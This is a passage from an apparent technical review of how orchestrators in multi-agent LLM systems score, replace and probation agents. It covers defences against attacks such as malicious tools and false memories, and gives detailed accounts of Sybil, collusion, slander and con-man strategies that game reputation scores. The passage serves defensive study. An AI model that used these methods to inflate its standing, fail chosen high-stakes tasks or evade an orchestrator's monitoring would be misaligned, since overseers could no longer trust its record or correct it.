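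Roles based on past results can also reflect luck. If the orchestrator tries enough ways of dividing D's tasks, it will eventually find one that groups most of the failures together. It should test the division on new work, for instance by giving D a few more interface bugs and another agent some database bugs. If D now fails on interface bugs too, a narrower role won't solve the problem. The new role also needs enough work to justify it. If all 25 remaining bugs are in the database, the orchestrator would have to find D a different job.

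The leader's role needs special care because a bad leader can misdirect all the other agents. Li and colleagues also tested Puppeteer, a system in which one controller directs the other agents. Its accuracy was 84.3% when all agents were honest, 77.8% when one ordinary agent lied, and 13.7% when the controller lied.

Some blockchains use past performance to choose their leaders, the computers that take turns proposing the next batch of transactions. A leader that is slow or has crashed holds up the rest. HammerHead, a scheduling method that Tsimos and colleagues proposed in 2023, scores each computer on how often it votes for other leaders' proposals. It periodically transfers turns from the lowest-scoring computers to the highest-scoring ones. A computer that loses its turns continues to vote, so it can earn them back.

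The coding group has no equivalent source of evidence about its orchestrator. The other agents see only their own tasks and messages, and the orchestrator controls who gets work. The programmer who runs the group should therefore judge the orchestrator by the finished software and be able to replace it without its agreement.

### Replacing an agent

Replacement makes sense when the fault lies in the agent itself and no other role would suit it. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish attackers from honest agents that attackers have misled. It replaces the attackers but keeps the misled agents and uses a language model to correct their replies.

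INFA-GUARD tells them apart using an agent's latest reply, how much that reply changed from the previous one, and the average of the agent's replies so far. It also uses who communicates with whom, since false information has to reach a misled agent through one of its links. If an agent seems misled but has no suspicious neighbour, the system reassesses both the agent and its neighbours. These judgements use several rounds of one conversation, but no record of earlier tasks.

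The table gives the attack success rate, the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and had random links. Like BlindGuard, the earlier system G-Safeguard cuts the links of suspected attackers, but it learns to recognise them from labelled examples.

| Attack success rate (%) | No defence, BlindGuard's tests | BlindGuard | No defence, INFA-GUARD's tests | G-Safeguard, INFA-GUARD's tests | INFA-GUARD |
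|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions, common-sense questions | 42.0 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| False instructions, general knowledge | 41.0 | 26.7 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| False instructions, school mathematics | 14.5 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Malicious tools | 39.8 | 17.7 | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| False memories | 24.7 | 6.7 | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

INFA-GUARD reduced attack success by more than BlindGuard in most rows, but their tests had different starting points, and only INFA-GUARD learned from labelled attacks. The comparison with G-Safeguard is fairer because both systems faced the same tests. INFA-GUARD did better against four of the five attacks and equally well against the other. INFA-GUARD also detects attackers differently from G-Safeguard, so replacement may not account for the whole gain. With a different language model, Qwen3-235B, another defence, AgentSafe,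 did better against malicious tools, with attack success of 0.3% compared with 3.7% for INFA-GUARD.

Learning from labelled attacks can also make a detector less useful against new ones. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on false instructions and tested it on false memories. It rated a compromised agent as more suspicious than a sound one in only 60% to 64% of comparisons, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. INFA-GUARD may have the same weakness, since it also needs labelled examples.

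INFA-GUARD's replacement method would be a poor choice for the coding group. It finds the agent least likely to be an attacker and copies that agent's model, role, memory and tools into the attacker's place. If A were the least suspicious agent, the group would get a second feature writer and lose its only bug fixer. The copy would also share any weakness or false belief that A had. The orchestrator should instead start a new agent with D's role and links, preferably with a different model if D's model seems to be the cause.

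### Regrouping around trusted agents

A group open to outsiders may have too many unreliable agents to replace them one by one. Lukas Klejnowski and colleagues developed Trusted Communities to handle this situation in desktop grids, where computers with different owners process one another's jobs. Agents that have come to trust each other form a closed group, and a manager invites reliable outsiders and expels members whose behaviour gets worse. Members save effort by skipping precautions they no longer need, such as sending the same job to several computers and comparing the answers.

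Dropping those precautions also removes a source of evidence. If the coding group let trusted agents skip E's review, it would finish more work, but it would take longer to notice a decline like D's. A closed group can shut out good newcomers that have had no chance to prove themselves. A group could reduce both problems by continuing to check a random sample of members' work and giving outsiders a few small jobs.

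Regrouping is hard to reverse because several agents change partners at once. It is too drastic a response to one bug fixer's decline, but it could make sense if the programmer opened the project to hundreds of outside agents.

### Handing over the work

Suppose D also fails on new interface bugs and no other agent has time to take over, so the orchestrator decides to replace D. The orchestrator should first stop giving D new tasks and find out what D has left unfinished. If a patch is nearly finished, D can complete it under review. Otherwise, the orchestrator should save the current code, the bug report, the test results and a list of what D has tried. An unrecorded, half-finished change could break the replacement's first patch.

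D's working memory is harder to deal with, because it may contain both useful knowledge and the notes that caused the failures. The newcomer should receive facts it can check, such as which files D changed and which tests failed, and treat D's explanations as guesses. For example, "the login test fails after this change" is safer to pass on than "the login code is correct, so the test must be wrong".

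The orchestrator also has to check what the other agents learned from D. Zhou and colleagues found that when a system dealt only with the attackers, and didn't also correct the agents they had misled, the attack success rate was 11% higher with false memories and 30% higher with malicious tools. D is not an attacker, but A may have written code that relies on one of D's mistaken explanations. The orchestrator can search A's notes for claims that came from D and test the ones that still affect current work.

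The orchestrator should first withdraw D's right to alter the shared code, then cancel any passwords or access keys D held, and only then give the newcomer access. If both agents could change the same files during the handover, one might overwrite the other's work, and it would be hard to tell whose patch caused a new fault. At first, the newcomer needs permission only to propose patches, which E can review and the orchestrator can add to the shared code.

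### Probation for the newcomer

The newcomer should begin with bugs that will do little harm if it fails to fix them. The system can base the newcomer's starting score on those of similar agents. *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2010) describes agents that generalise from partners they know to partners they have never met.

The length of probation depends on how much harm a bad agent would do if it were kept. Suppose the newcomer passes if it completes at least four of its first five tasks. An agent with a 90% success rate would have a 92% chance of passing, and one with a 50% success rate would have a 19% chance. If the newcomer had to complete at least eight of ten tasks, those chances would be 93% and 5%. The longer test lets through far fewer bad agents, but it would use up ten of the 25 remaining bugs.

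These figures assume that the probation tasks resemble the later ones. If the newcomer gets only easy bugs, almost any agent will pass. The orchestrator can start with easy bugs, then add a few typical database bugs before giving the newcomer full permissions.

### A way back for an agent removed in error

The orchestrator can restore D only if it has saved D's instructions, settings and working memory. It should keep this copy at least until the newcomer finishes probation. It also needs a way to collect new evidence about D.

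A useful model is MiniRep, which restricts an agent for at least the next three tasks after flagging one of its answers. The agent still answers each question, but its answers have almost no influence on the result. Once it has given three acceptable answers in a row, each further one makes the record of suspicion fade faster, so the agent recovers mainly by doing good work. An answer is acceptable if MiniRep doesn't flag it and its quality is no more than 0.05 below the group's median.

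The orchestrator could similarly give D copies of bugs that the newcomer is fixing, test D's patches and then discard them. This uses computing time but can't damage the software. D's cumulative sum is 8.91 after the monitored tasks, so D would need 16 successes in a row to bring it back to zero. A shorter trial would be enough if the orchestrator found a specific cause, such as a misleading note, and D did well once the note was removed.

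The newcomer's results are also evidence about D. Suppose the newcomer fails to fix three of its first five typical bugs. An agent with a 50% success rate is about 39 times as likely to produce that result as one with a 90% success rate. The newcomer may be no better than D, or the bugs may be harder than the orchestrator assumed. Before replacing the newcomer, the orchestrator should give A the three unfixed bugs. If A also fails, the bugs are probably harder than assumed, and the orchestrator has a reason to bring D back.

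## False identities and the limits of preventing them

Suppose the programmer now opens the coding group to outside agents, and D belongs to an owner who earns a fee for each task D receives. The owner can register extra names, called Sybils, and run D or a copy of it under each one.

Extra names make it easier for a bad agent to get in. An agent with a 50% success rate has a 19% chance of passing the five-task probation described earlier. If the owner enters ten such agents under different names and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. With the ten-task probation, the chance is still 43%.

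Once in the system, Sybils can praise one another to win a better role, or complain about a rival until the orchestrator replaces it. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) describes an attack in which a Sybil does some honest work for another agent, then falsely reports that it did a lot of work for a competitor. This lowers the competitor's score, and the attacker gets the next job. If the orchestrator removes an agent, its owner can bring it back under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing.

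### Telling names from agents

An agent that meets a stranger over a network sees only messages. If no trusted authority vouches for the stranger's identity, the agent can test that identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for it. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that both methods let through Sybils, multiple identities controlled by one party, even on a network that delivers every message.

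To test names directly, the agent can give each one a different computational puzzle and a time limit. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in time, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can solve 50 puzzles and present 50 names. The agent must also test all the names at once, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and present any number of names.

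Vouching has similar problems. Suppose an agent accepts any name that five accepted names vouch for. An attacker that gets five names accepted, using five computers or one powerful one, can then use them to vouch for any number of others. The honest agents also have to run their tests at the same time. If 100 of them test at different times, an attacker with the minimum computing power can show a different name to each group of five and get 20 names accepted.

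Without an authority, a group can keep Sybils out only if three conditions hold: all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every name at the same time, and more participants vouch for each accepted name than there are faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. They are no more realistic for language-model agents, whose owners range from hobbyists to companies with data centres. A test of skill would not help either, because one capable model can pass it under any number of names.

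Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that derives each computer's name partly from its internet address, and so relies on the organisation that allocates addresses. A change in how computers get addresses could remove that protection. Setting up an explicit authority is also difficult. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each participant gets only one identity, and that in practice someone has to check manually or in person.

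### Two names that rate only each other

If a group can't keep Sybils out, the damage depends partly on how much they can gain from its scoring rule. In the earlier EigenTrust example, A gave a tenth of its trust to D, and D's own trust went back to the pre-trusted agents, A and B. Suppose D now registers one Sybil, S, and the two give all their trust to each other. With the restart weight still at 0.2, the scores must satisfy

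A = 0.8 × B + 0.1

B = 0.8 × 0.9 × A + 0.1

D = 0.8 × (0.1 × A + S)

S = 0.8 × D

| | A | B | D | S | D and S together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the Sybil | 0.491 | 0.469 | 0.039 | – | 0.039 |
| With the Sybil | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.170 |

D's score has more than doubled, although D has done no extra work. A walker that reaches D now goes back and forth between D and S, making five visits on average before it jumps back to A or B.

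More Sybils inside the ring would not raise the total of 0.170. The walker can enter only through A's link to D, and it has the same chance of jumping away at each step, however many Sybils the ring contains. If D divided its trust among ten Sybils that each rated only D, D's score would still be 0.094. Earning more trust from A would help D more, since getting a fifth of A's trust instead of a tenth would raise the total to 0.295.

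This limit depends on honest pre-trusted agents. Without any, A and B together lose a tenth of their remaining score to D and S every two rounds, so D and S end up with everything. Making every name pre-trusted doesn't solve the problem, because each Sybil then gets its own share of the jumps. D and one Sybil would together hold 0.585 of all trust, and with nine Sybils the group would hold 0.862. If A were the attacker, A and one Sybil that rated only each other would hold 0.9.

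Sybils can also exploit the correction for group size, which multiplies each score by the number of agents. With ten Sybils, the group appears to have 13 members, and D's corrected score rises from 0.12 to 1.23, above the average of 1.

*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) tested similar attacks on EigenTrust in a simulated online market. One Sybil raised the attacker's score measurably, and with 50 Sybils the score more than doubled. Extra Sybils probably continued to help because the attackers had also rated honest traders, and each new Sybil diverted some of the attacker's trust from those traders. Pre-trusted attackers were the most dangerous. Their Sybils scored nine times as high on average as those of other attackers, and creating them lowered the attacker's own score by only about 5%.

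### Why a symmetric score cannot be Sybil-proof

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that the problem extends beyond EigenTrust to every symmetric score. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so swapping two agents' names just swaps their scores.

Sybil-proofness can be defined in two ways. A score is value Sybil-proof if none of an attacker's names can score higher than the attacker would with one name. It is rank Sybil-proof if none of those names can reach the score of an agent that would otherwise rank above the attacker.

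Symmetric scores fail because an attacker can copy the whole group. Suppose D creates A′, B′ and D′, which rate one another exactly as A, B and D do. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give A′ the same score as A, and D's owner controls a name that ranks level with the most trusted agent. The only symmetric rules that avoid this are useless because they give everyone the same score. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, states that no symmetric score is rank Sybil-proof, even if the attacker can add only one name.

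This attack doesn't work against a score that each observer calculates from its own viewpoint. If A is the observer, it has links to the real B and D but none to the copies, so the copies get only the trust that D passes on. EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents have a similar effect. Strictly, EigenTrust isn't symmetric, since it treats A differently from A′, though Traupman classes it as symmetric because everyone uses the same pre-trusted agents. It isn't Sybil-proof either, and the ring of D and S is a counterexample, so breaking the symmetry is necessary but not sufficient for Sybil-proofness.

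Maximum flow is one rule that gets closer. It treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the observer. A's net counts were 18 for B and 2 for D, so D's score from A's viewpoint is 2. Maximum flow is value Sybil-proof because, whatever D and its Sybils claim about one another, only two units can pass from A to D, so none of them can score above 2.

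It is not rank Sybil-proof, as Loiseau notes, because D can lower other agents' scores. Suppose B rates E at 1 and D rates E at 3. E's score from A's viewpoint is then 3, with one unit through B and two through D, so E ranks above D. If D withdraws its rating, E drops to 1 and D moves ahead without improving its own score. D could make this less obvious by transferring the rating to a Sybil that nobody trusts.

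Loiseau lists another rule, PathRank, as Sybil-proof by both definitions. It ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust from the observer, with stronger ratings counting as shorter steps. If E ranks above D, E's shortest chain can't pass through D, so D can't lengthen it. However, PathRank ignores every chain except the shortest one, so an agent that 20 colleagues trust may rank no higher than an agent that only one trusts.

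### When every Sybil can collect

Both of Cheng and Friedman's definitions consider each of the attacker's identities separately. That makes sense if the group fills one vacancy with the highest-scoring agent, but it is not enough if the group admits every agent that reaches a cut-off. With maximum flow and a cut-off of 2, A would admit D and 100 of its Sybils, because each of them can score 2.

Seuken and Parkes studied this problem in networks such as file sharing, where members do work for one another. A member's score reflects how much work it has done compared with how much it has received, and members with high scores get served first. An attacker who controls a Sybil with a good score can use up that score to get work and then abandon the Sybil, without lowering the attacker's own score.

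In their 2011 paper, they proved that this kind of attack is always possible if the scoring rule has four properties:

- Adding an agent with no links changes nobody's score.
- From each observer's viewpoint, other agents' scores do not depend on their names.
- One favourable report from a known agent can be enough to raise a stranger's score.
- An agent can't raise its own score or lower anyone else's by making false reports.

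Suppose D has done some work for A. A stranger, K, then does a job for D, and D truthfully reports it to A. By the third property, this report can raise K's score enough for A to work for K. Now D creates a Sybil, S. A knows no more about S than it knew about K, so by the second property the same report about S must raise S's score by as much. D falsely reports that S did the job, and A works for S. Seuken and Parkes concluded that the attacker had gained work without doing any more itself, and called the attack strongly beneficial.

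Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a flaw in this proof. D had to do some work for A before A would believe its reports, so the attack had a cost. They defined the cost of an attack as all the work that the attacker's identities do for honest agents, and the profit as all the work those identities eventually receive. An attack is strongly beneficial if it brings a profit at no cost, or if the ratio of profit to cost grows without limit as the attacker adds Sybils. An attack with one Sybil that gets one job does not meet this definition. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

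Stannat and colleagues then restored the impossibility result by adding the condition that when an agent vouches for another stranger, the scores of the strangers it has already vouched for must not fall. D can then use the same past work to vouch for any number of Sybils. If each Sybil's score is high enough to get it some work, D's profit grows without limit as it adds Sybils, even though D does no more work itself.

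Nobody can predict how much work a network will give an attacker, so Stannat and colleagues also defined cost and profit in terms of scores. The profit is the total score of all the attacker's names. The cost is the score the attacker would have if those names merged into one, which removes the ratings they gave each other. Applied to D's attack, these definitions give:

| Scoring rule | Cost | Profit with one Sybil | Profit with 100 Sybils |
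|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, from A's viewpoint | 2 | 4 | 202 |
| EigenTrust | 0.039 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Maximum flow is value Sybil-proof, because no name scores above 2, but it allows a strongly beneficial attack. EigenTrust is not value Sybil-proof, because D's score rises from 0.039 to 0.094, but D's profit stays at 4.3 times its cost no matter how many Sybils it adds. Stannat and colleagues also describe maximum flow as rank Sybil-proof, but the example in which D overtakes E contradicts this.

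Limiting the total also affects honest agents. One condition Stannat and colleagues use to rule out strongly beneficial attacks is that all the strangers one agent vouches for together receive no more than a single stranger would have. If B honestly recommends ten good agents, they must split that amount. Some will therefore score lower than their work deserves, which weakens the reward for doing it.

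Limiting scores does not always limit the damage an attacker can do. Stannat and colleagues give the example of personalised PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust that calculates scores from one observer's viewpoint. No score can exceed one, but an attacker with a single Sybil can still get far more work than it contributes if the two give each other very large ratings. In the coding group, a Sybil that just passed the cut-off for changing shared code could do as much harm as one with a much higher score.

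Seuken and Parkes also found a partial solution in their 2011 paper. The group recalculates an agent's score with every possible set of up to K agents removed, and keeps the lowest result. This prevents strongly beneficial attacks that use up to K Sybils, as long as the work an agent has done limits how much its reports can change other agents' scores. The number of calculations rises quickly with K. In a group of 100, each score takes about 5,000 calculations if K is 2 and more than 70 million if K is 5. The method also leaves out good agents that only a few members know.

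*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) restates the choice in terms of how far trust spreads. If trusting D means also serving everyone D recommends, strongly beneficial attacks are unavoidable. A weaker form of trust in D's recommendations can prevent those attacks, but it still allows attacks whose gain is at most a fixed multiple of what the attacker puts in. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines a related trade-off between Sybil resistance, independence from trusted parties and generality. It aims for a score that tolerates Sybils.

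### Returning under a new name

An attacker can also use false names one after another. D's score was 0.53 after the five monitored tasks. If new agents start at the group's typical 0.85, D's owner can raise that score by 0.32 by registering D again under a new name. Starting new agents at 0.5 would remove this gain, but every honest newcomer would begin with a lower score than D.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how badly a community has to treat newcomers to discourage cheating. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other player loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but players can change names for free.

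Agents can discourage cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated, but a cheat who can change names escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The threat of removal then works only if newcomers are worse off than veterans in good standing by at least as much as a veteran would gain by cheating. Making newcomers worse off than agents with bad records isn't enough, because an agent decides whether to start cheating while its record is still good. A removed agent will return whenever being a newcomer is better than staying out.

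Friedman and Resnick's solution is to require dues from newcomers, who must cooperate with any veteran they meet even though the veteran sometimes cheats them. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to discourage veterans from cheating each other. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains one point. It has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, when it would lose an average of 1.11 points by starting again as a newcomer, so the expected loss cancels the gain.

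An honest newcomer loses about one point in its first round and later recovers about half of it by cheating other newcomers. The average payoff is 0.95 points per round, compared with one if everybody cooperated. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in large groups where players sometimes make mistakes. For example, it wouldn't help much if veterans trusted newcomers except after a round in which someone cheated, because somebody in a large group makes a mistake in almost every round, and veterans would hardly ever trust newcomers.

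In the coding group, the minor bugs that newcomers fix during probation could serve as their dues. Unlike throwaway test tasks, this work benefits the group. But dues discourage only bad behaviour that an owner can control. If D got worse because of misleading notes that its owner doesn't know about, the prospect of facing dues again won't improve its work.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it works poorly when some participants are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee would have to be about 111 points to stop wealthy players from cheating and then paying to return. A poor player can expect to earn only about ten points before leaving, so it would never join.

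Requiring deposits that cheaters forfeit also has limits. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider) examines blockchain networks that confiscate deposits as a punishment. An attacker can keep some of its identities out of an attack or attack with several at once, and the paper proves that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both.

Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that each person can get only once in each community. Members would refuse to cooperate with anyone who had no certificate, so a cheat could not start again with a clean record, and honest newcomers would not have to accept worse treatment while they built a reputation. An intermediary could sign the certificate without seeing the name on it, which would keep the person anonymous within the community. But the intermediary would still have to check that nobody applied twice, so the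 group would need the kind of central authority that Douceur described.

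## False ratings and misplaced credit

Even if an authority checks identities, so that D's owner can enter D only once, the orchestrator can still make the wrong change. An agent with a genuine identity can lie about others, choose which tasks to fail, or earn its credit on unrelated work.

### Praise that keeps a bad agent

After the five monitored tasks, D's score was 0.53, below the demotion line of 0.6. Suppose another agent, F, has a deal with D's owner and falsely reports three successes with D. If the orchestrator counts these reports the same as its own results, D's score rises to 0.603 and D keeps its role. Ten false successes would put D above the newcomer's score of 0.70.

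The deviation test in RAPS would not stop F's report of three successes, because the report differs from the orchestrator's own estimate by 1.3, which is below the limit of 2 in the earlier example. Giving reports a tenth of the weight of first-hand results works better, since F would then need about 29 false successes to save D. F could still send them in small batches that each pass the test.

The orchestrator could also ask for proof that each reported task took place. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru explain in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that colluding agents get around this by giving each other real jobs and rating the work highly. They earn credit this way faster than honest agents do from ordinary work. Finding every such group in a large network is computationally hard, so defenders have to rely on approximate methods.

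### Blame that removes a good agent

False blame may never be corrected, because an agent that has been removed does no more work that could disprove it, whereas a falsely praised agent keeps working, and its continued failures eventually contradict the praise.

Each removal can also make the next one easier. Suppose ten agents rate one another, three of them are attackers, and the group removes any agent that more than half of the raters vote against. The attackers can't remove anyone alone at first, but they can wait until an honest agent has a run of bad luck and some honest raters vote against it too.

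| Honest agents removed | Raters left | Attackers' share of votes | Honest votes the attackers still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 38% | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 43% | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 0 |

After five removals, the attackers can remove everyone else without help. If 30% of the votes were enough to remove an agent, they could have done so from the start. Replacing each removed agent with an honest one would keep the attackers' share at 30%, but only if newcomers could vote immediately, which would also make it easier for new attackers to gain influence.

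Requiring more complaints before removing an agent brings back the trade-off between false removals and late ones. Hoffman and colleagues point out that if a group of attackers behaves well except for slandering one agent, its complaints may look just like deserved ones. Ignoring all negative reports would prevent slander, but it would also prevent honest agents from warning each other.

Attackers can also protect a bad agent by directing blame at its reviewer. Many systems give less weight to reports from agents with low scores, so D's owner could have F complain about E, which reviews D's patches. If E's score fell far enough, the orchestrator would discount E's accurate reports about D.

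### Accomplices with good records

An agent that does good work can use the trust it earns to vouch for a bad one, as the spies did for their accomplices in Kamvar and colleagues' test of EigenTrust. *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, 2007) measured the damage in a similar simulation with 100 ordinary honest peers and five pre-trusted ones.

Donato and colleagues added two measures to EigenTrust. A peer's badness is the sum of the complaints about it, each weighted by the complainer's EigenTrust score. This identifies the accomplices but not the spies, since nobody has reason to complain about a spy's files. A peer's dishonesty is the total badness of the peers it has rated, which does identify the spies. This measure should count only favourable ratings, because otherwise an honest complaint about a bad peer would raise the complainer's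 dishonesty.

| Attackers and spies, as a share of peers | Fake downloads, EigenTrust alone | Fake downloads, with both measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 25% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 56% | 2% |
| 70% | 60% | 2% |

The measures worked less well when the accomplices supplied fakes but rated others honestly. When 70% of peers were attackers, the measures reduced fake downloads from 42% to 12%. The measures can also penalise honest peers, which sometimes supplied a bad file by mistake. A cut-off at the average penalised many honest peers when attackers were rare, but tuning the cut-offs kept the share of honest peers penalised below 3%.

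Donato and colleagues did not simulate false blame, leaving it for future work. This is a serious gap because a spy's good record gives its complaints extra weight. If a spy falsely accused B after A had vouched for B, B's badness and A's dishonesty would both rise, so one lie could count against two honest agents.

In the coding group, an orchestrator that judges agents only by the quality of their work would replace D and keep the accomplice that vouched for it. The accomplice could then recommend another bad agent as D's replacement. To prevent this, the orchestrator needs to record who recommended D and how those recommendations turned out.

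### Building a record and then spending it

An agent can also do good work until its score is high, fail when failing pays, and then rebuild. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, proved that an agent can repeat this cycle forever against four kinds of trust model, including FIRE and models that use Beta scores. If a Beta score never forgets, the number of successes needed to return to a score of T after each failure is

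T / (1 − T)

After a failure, an agent needs four successes to return to a score of 0.8 and nine to return to 0.9, however many times it has failed before. The score is accurate as an average, since an agent that fails one task in five has an 80% success rate. This is dangerous because an attacker chooses which task to fail, so it could fix four spelling mistakes and then put a security hole in the login page.

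If a trust model forgets old results, an agent needs fewer successes to recover from a failure. FIRE reduces a result's weight as it ages. The table shows how many successes an agent needs after each failure to bring its weighted success rate back to 90%. Salehi-Abari and White calculated the figures for FIRE, which are rounded up here. The last row follows from the Beta formula.

| Share of a result's weight kept after each task | Successes needed after each failure |
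|---|---|
| 78% | 5 |
| 88% | 6 |
| 94% | 7 |
| 97% | 8 |
| 100% (no forgetting) | 9 |

With the fastest forgetting, an agent can fail one task in six and still show a success rate of at least 90% just before each failure. But keeping the full history helps an agent that permanently turns bad. After 100 successes, such an agent would have to fail 67 times in a row before its Beta score fell below 0.6. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, five failures would be enough. The best forgetting rate therefore depends on whether the group more needs to guard against repeated small betrayals or one lasting change.

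The cumulative-sum test has a similar weakness. With the settings used for D, three successes cancel out one failure, so an agent that failed every fourth task would never set off the alarm. Its Beta score would also settle above the demotion line of 0.6, with or without forgetting. The orchestrator would therefore keep the agent, even if the tasks it failed were the most important ones.

Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, makes recovery harder after each failure by shrinking the reward for later successes and increasing the penalty for later failures. Suppose the reward starts at 0.1, the penalty starts at 0.2, and the penalty moves a tenth of the way towards its maximum after each failure. The agent then needs four successes to recover from its first failure, eight from its second and 15 from its third. This stops the cycle, but it also penalises honest mistakes. A sound agent with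 a 90% success rate averages nine successes between failures, so after its third failure it would usually fail again before recovering.

Attackers can take turns cheating. Hoffman and colleagues describe teams in which some members behave well and support the reputations of those that cheat, then swap roles with them when the cheats' scores fall too low. An orchestrator that removes only the agents currently failing leaves the other attackers in place.

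### Failing the tasks that matter most

An attacker can keep a high score without false ratings if the score treats every task as equally important. Suppose an agent completes nine jobs worth $1 each and fails one worth $100. Its Beta score is 0.83 if all jobs count equally, but 0.09 if they are weighted by dollar value.

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested this attack and others in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a planned attack. Buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them 14 days after each sale. In the models that used reports, every buyer reported honestly to all the others, so the attacks worked without any false ratings.

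The simulation covered five trust models. Tran and Cohen's model uses only a buyer's own experience. The Beta system, TRAVOS, and Yu and Singh's model also use other buyers' reports. In Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen designed themselves, a seller must set aside trust units in proportion to the value of each sale and loses them if it cheats. The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, so cheating is more profitable than honesty wherever the figure is above 100.

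| Trust model | Cheats at random | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then changes name | Several attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 | 139 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 126 | 59 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 | 74 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 | 270 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 35 | 101 | 578 |

Cheating only on large sales required no extra accounts, and it was profitable against every model except Basic Trunits, whose penalties grow with the value of the sale. The attacks in the last two columns relied on new accounts. The combined attack beat every model, even though the attackers did not know which one the market used. They ran different attacks from different accounts, and the accounts whose attacks succeeded attracted more sales.

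TRAVOS did worse than the simpler Beta system against the attack on large sales. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough experience with a seller, it stops using other buyers' reports, so it may miss warnings that the seller has begun to cheat. An orchestrator that relied only on its own long record of D could miss similar warnings.

These results come from one example run for each combination, though Kerr and Cohen say other runs were very similar. A market where two-thirds of sellers cheat is also harsher than most working groups. Still, the attackers used arbitrary settings and might have profited more with tuned ones.

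Slow feedback gives an attacker time to cheat more than once before its score falls. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, found that this works well for an agent that is about to leave. A coding agent could do the same with flaws that pass the tests and appear only after release. Until then, the orchestrator might promote the agent for the flawed patches.

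### Credit earned at another skill

Xia and Wang's formula for borrowing results between related skills lets an agent win a role without doing any of the work that the role requires. Suppose an agent has completed B easy tasks in one skill with an average result of o, and has never tried the related skill it wants to be chosen for. Each borrowed result has a weight of β, so the agent's estimated ability at the new skill is

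(β × B × o) / (β × B) = o

The amount of evidence and the weight cancel out, so one perfect result on the easy skill gives the agent a perfect score on the other skill, just as a thousand would. In the coding group, an outsider that had corrected one line of documentation but never worked on a database could outrank an agent with 18 successes in 20 database changes. The orchestrator would then give the outsider the database role.

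Xia and Wang tested this attack using the AppWorld results. They added an agent that had perfect results on a note-taking app but could not do phone tasks and had no record on them. Honest agents' results on the two apps were closely correlated, so using results on one app to estimate ability on the other seemed reasonable. Without the attacker, the system chose the best agent for phone tasks. After a single note-taking result from the attacker, the system chose it instead, although its true ability on phone tasks was 0.94 below the best agent's on a scale from 0 to 1.

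The attack can also mislead the group about whether to use separate scores for each skill. Without the attacker, choosing agents by skill improved the average result by 0.19. When the system included the attacker in calculating the overall scores, choosing by skill appeared to worsen results by 0.06. An operator who believed this figure might go back to one overall score and lose the benefit of choosing by skill.

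Limiting how many easy tasks an agent can count doesn't help, because one easy task is enough. Reducing the weight of borrowed results doesn't help either, unless the weight falls to zero. Setting the weights from measured correlations worked well with honest agents but failed against the attacker, because the attacker used two skills that were correlated. Xia and Wang could identify attackers perfectly by looking for agents with flawless results in one skill and none in the other, but this made no difference unless the system acted on the warning.

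The only defence that worked was a rule that an agent can't borrow results for a skill it has never tried. This reduced the loss from 0.94 to zero and kept the benefit of choosing by skill. An attacker can get around the rule by deliberately attempting the target skill and failing. After m failures and B perfect results on the easy skill, its score is

(β × B) / (β × B + m)

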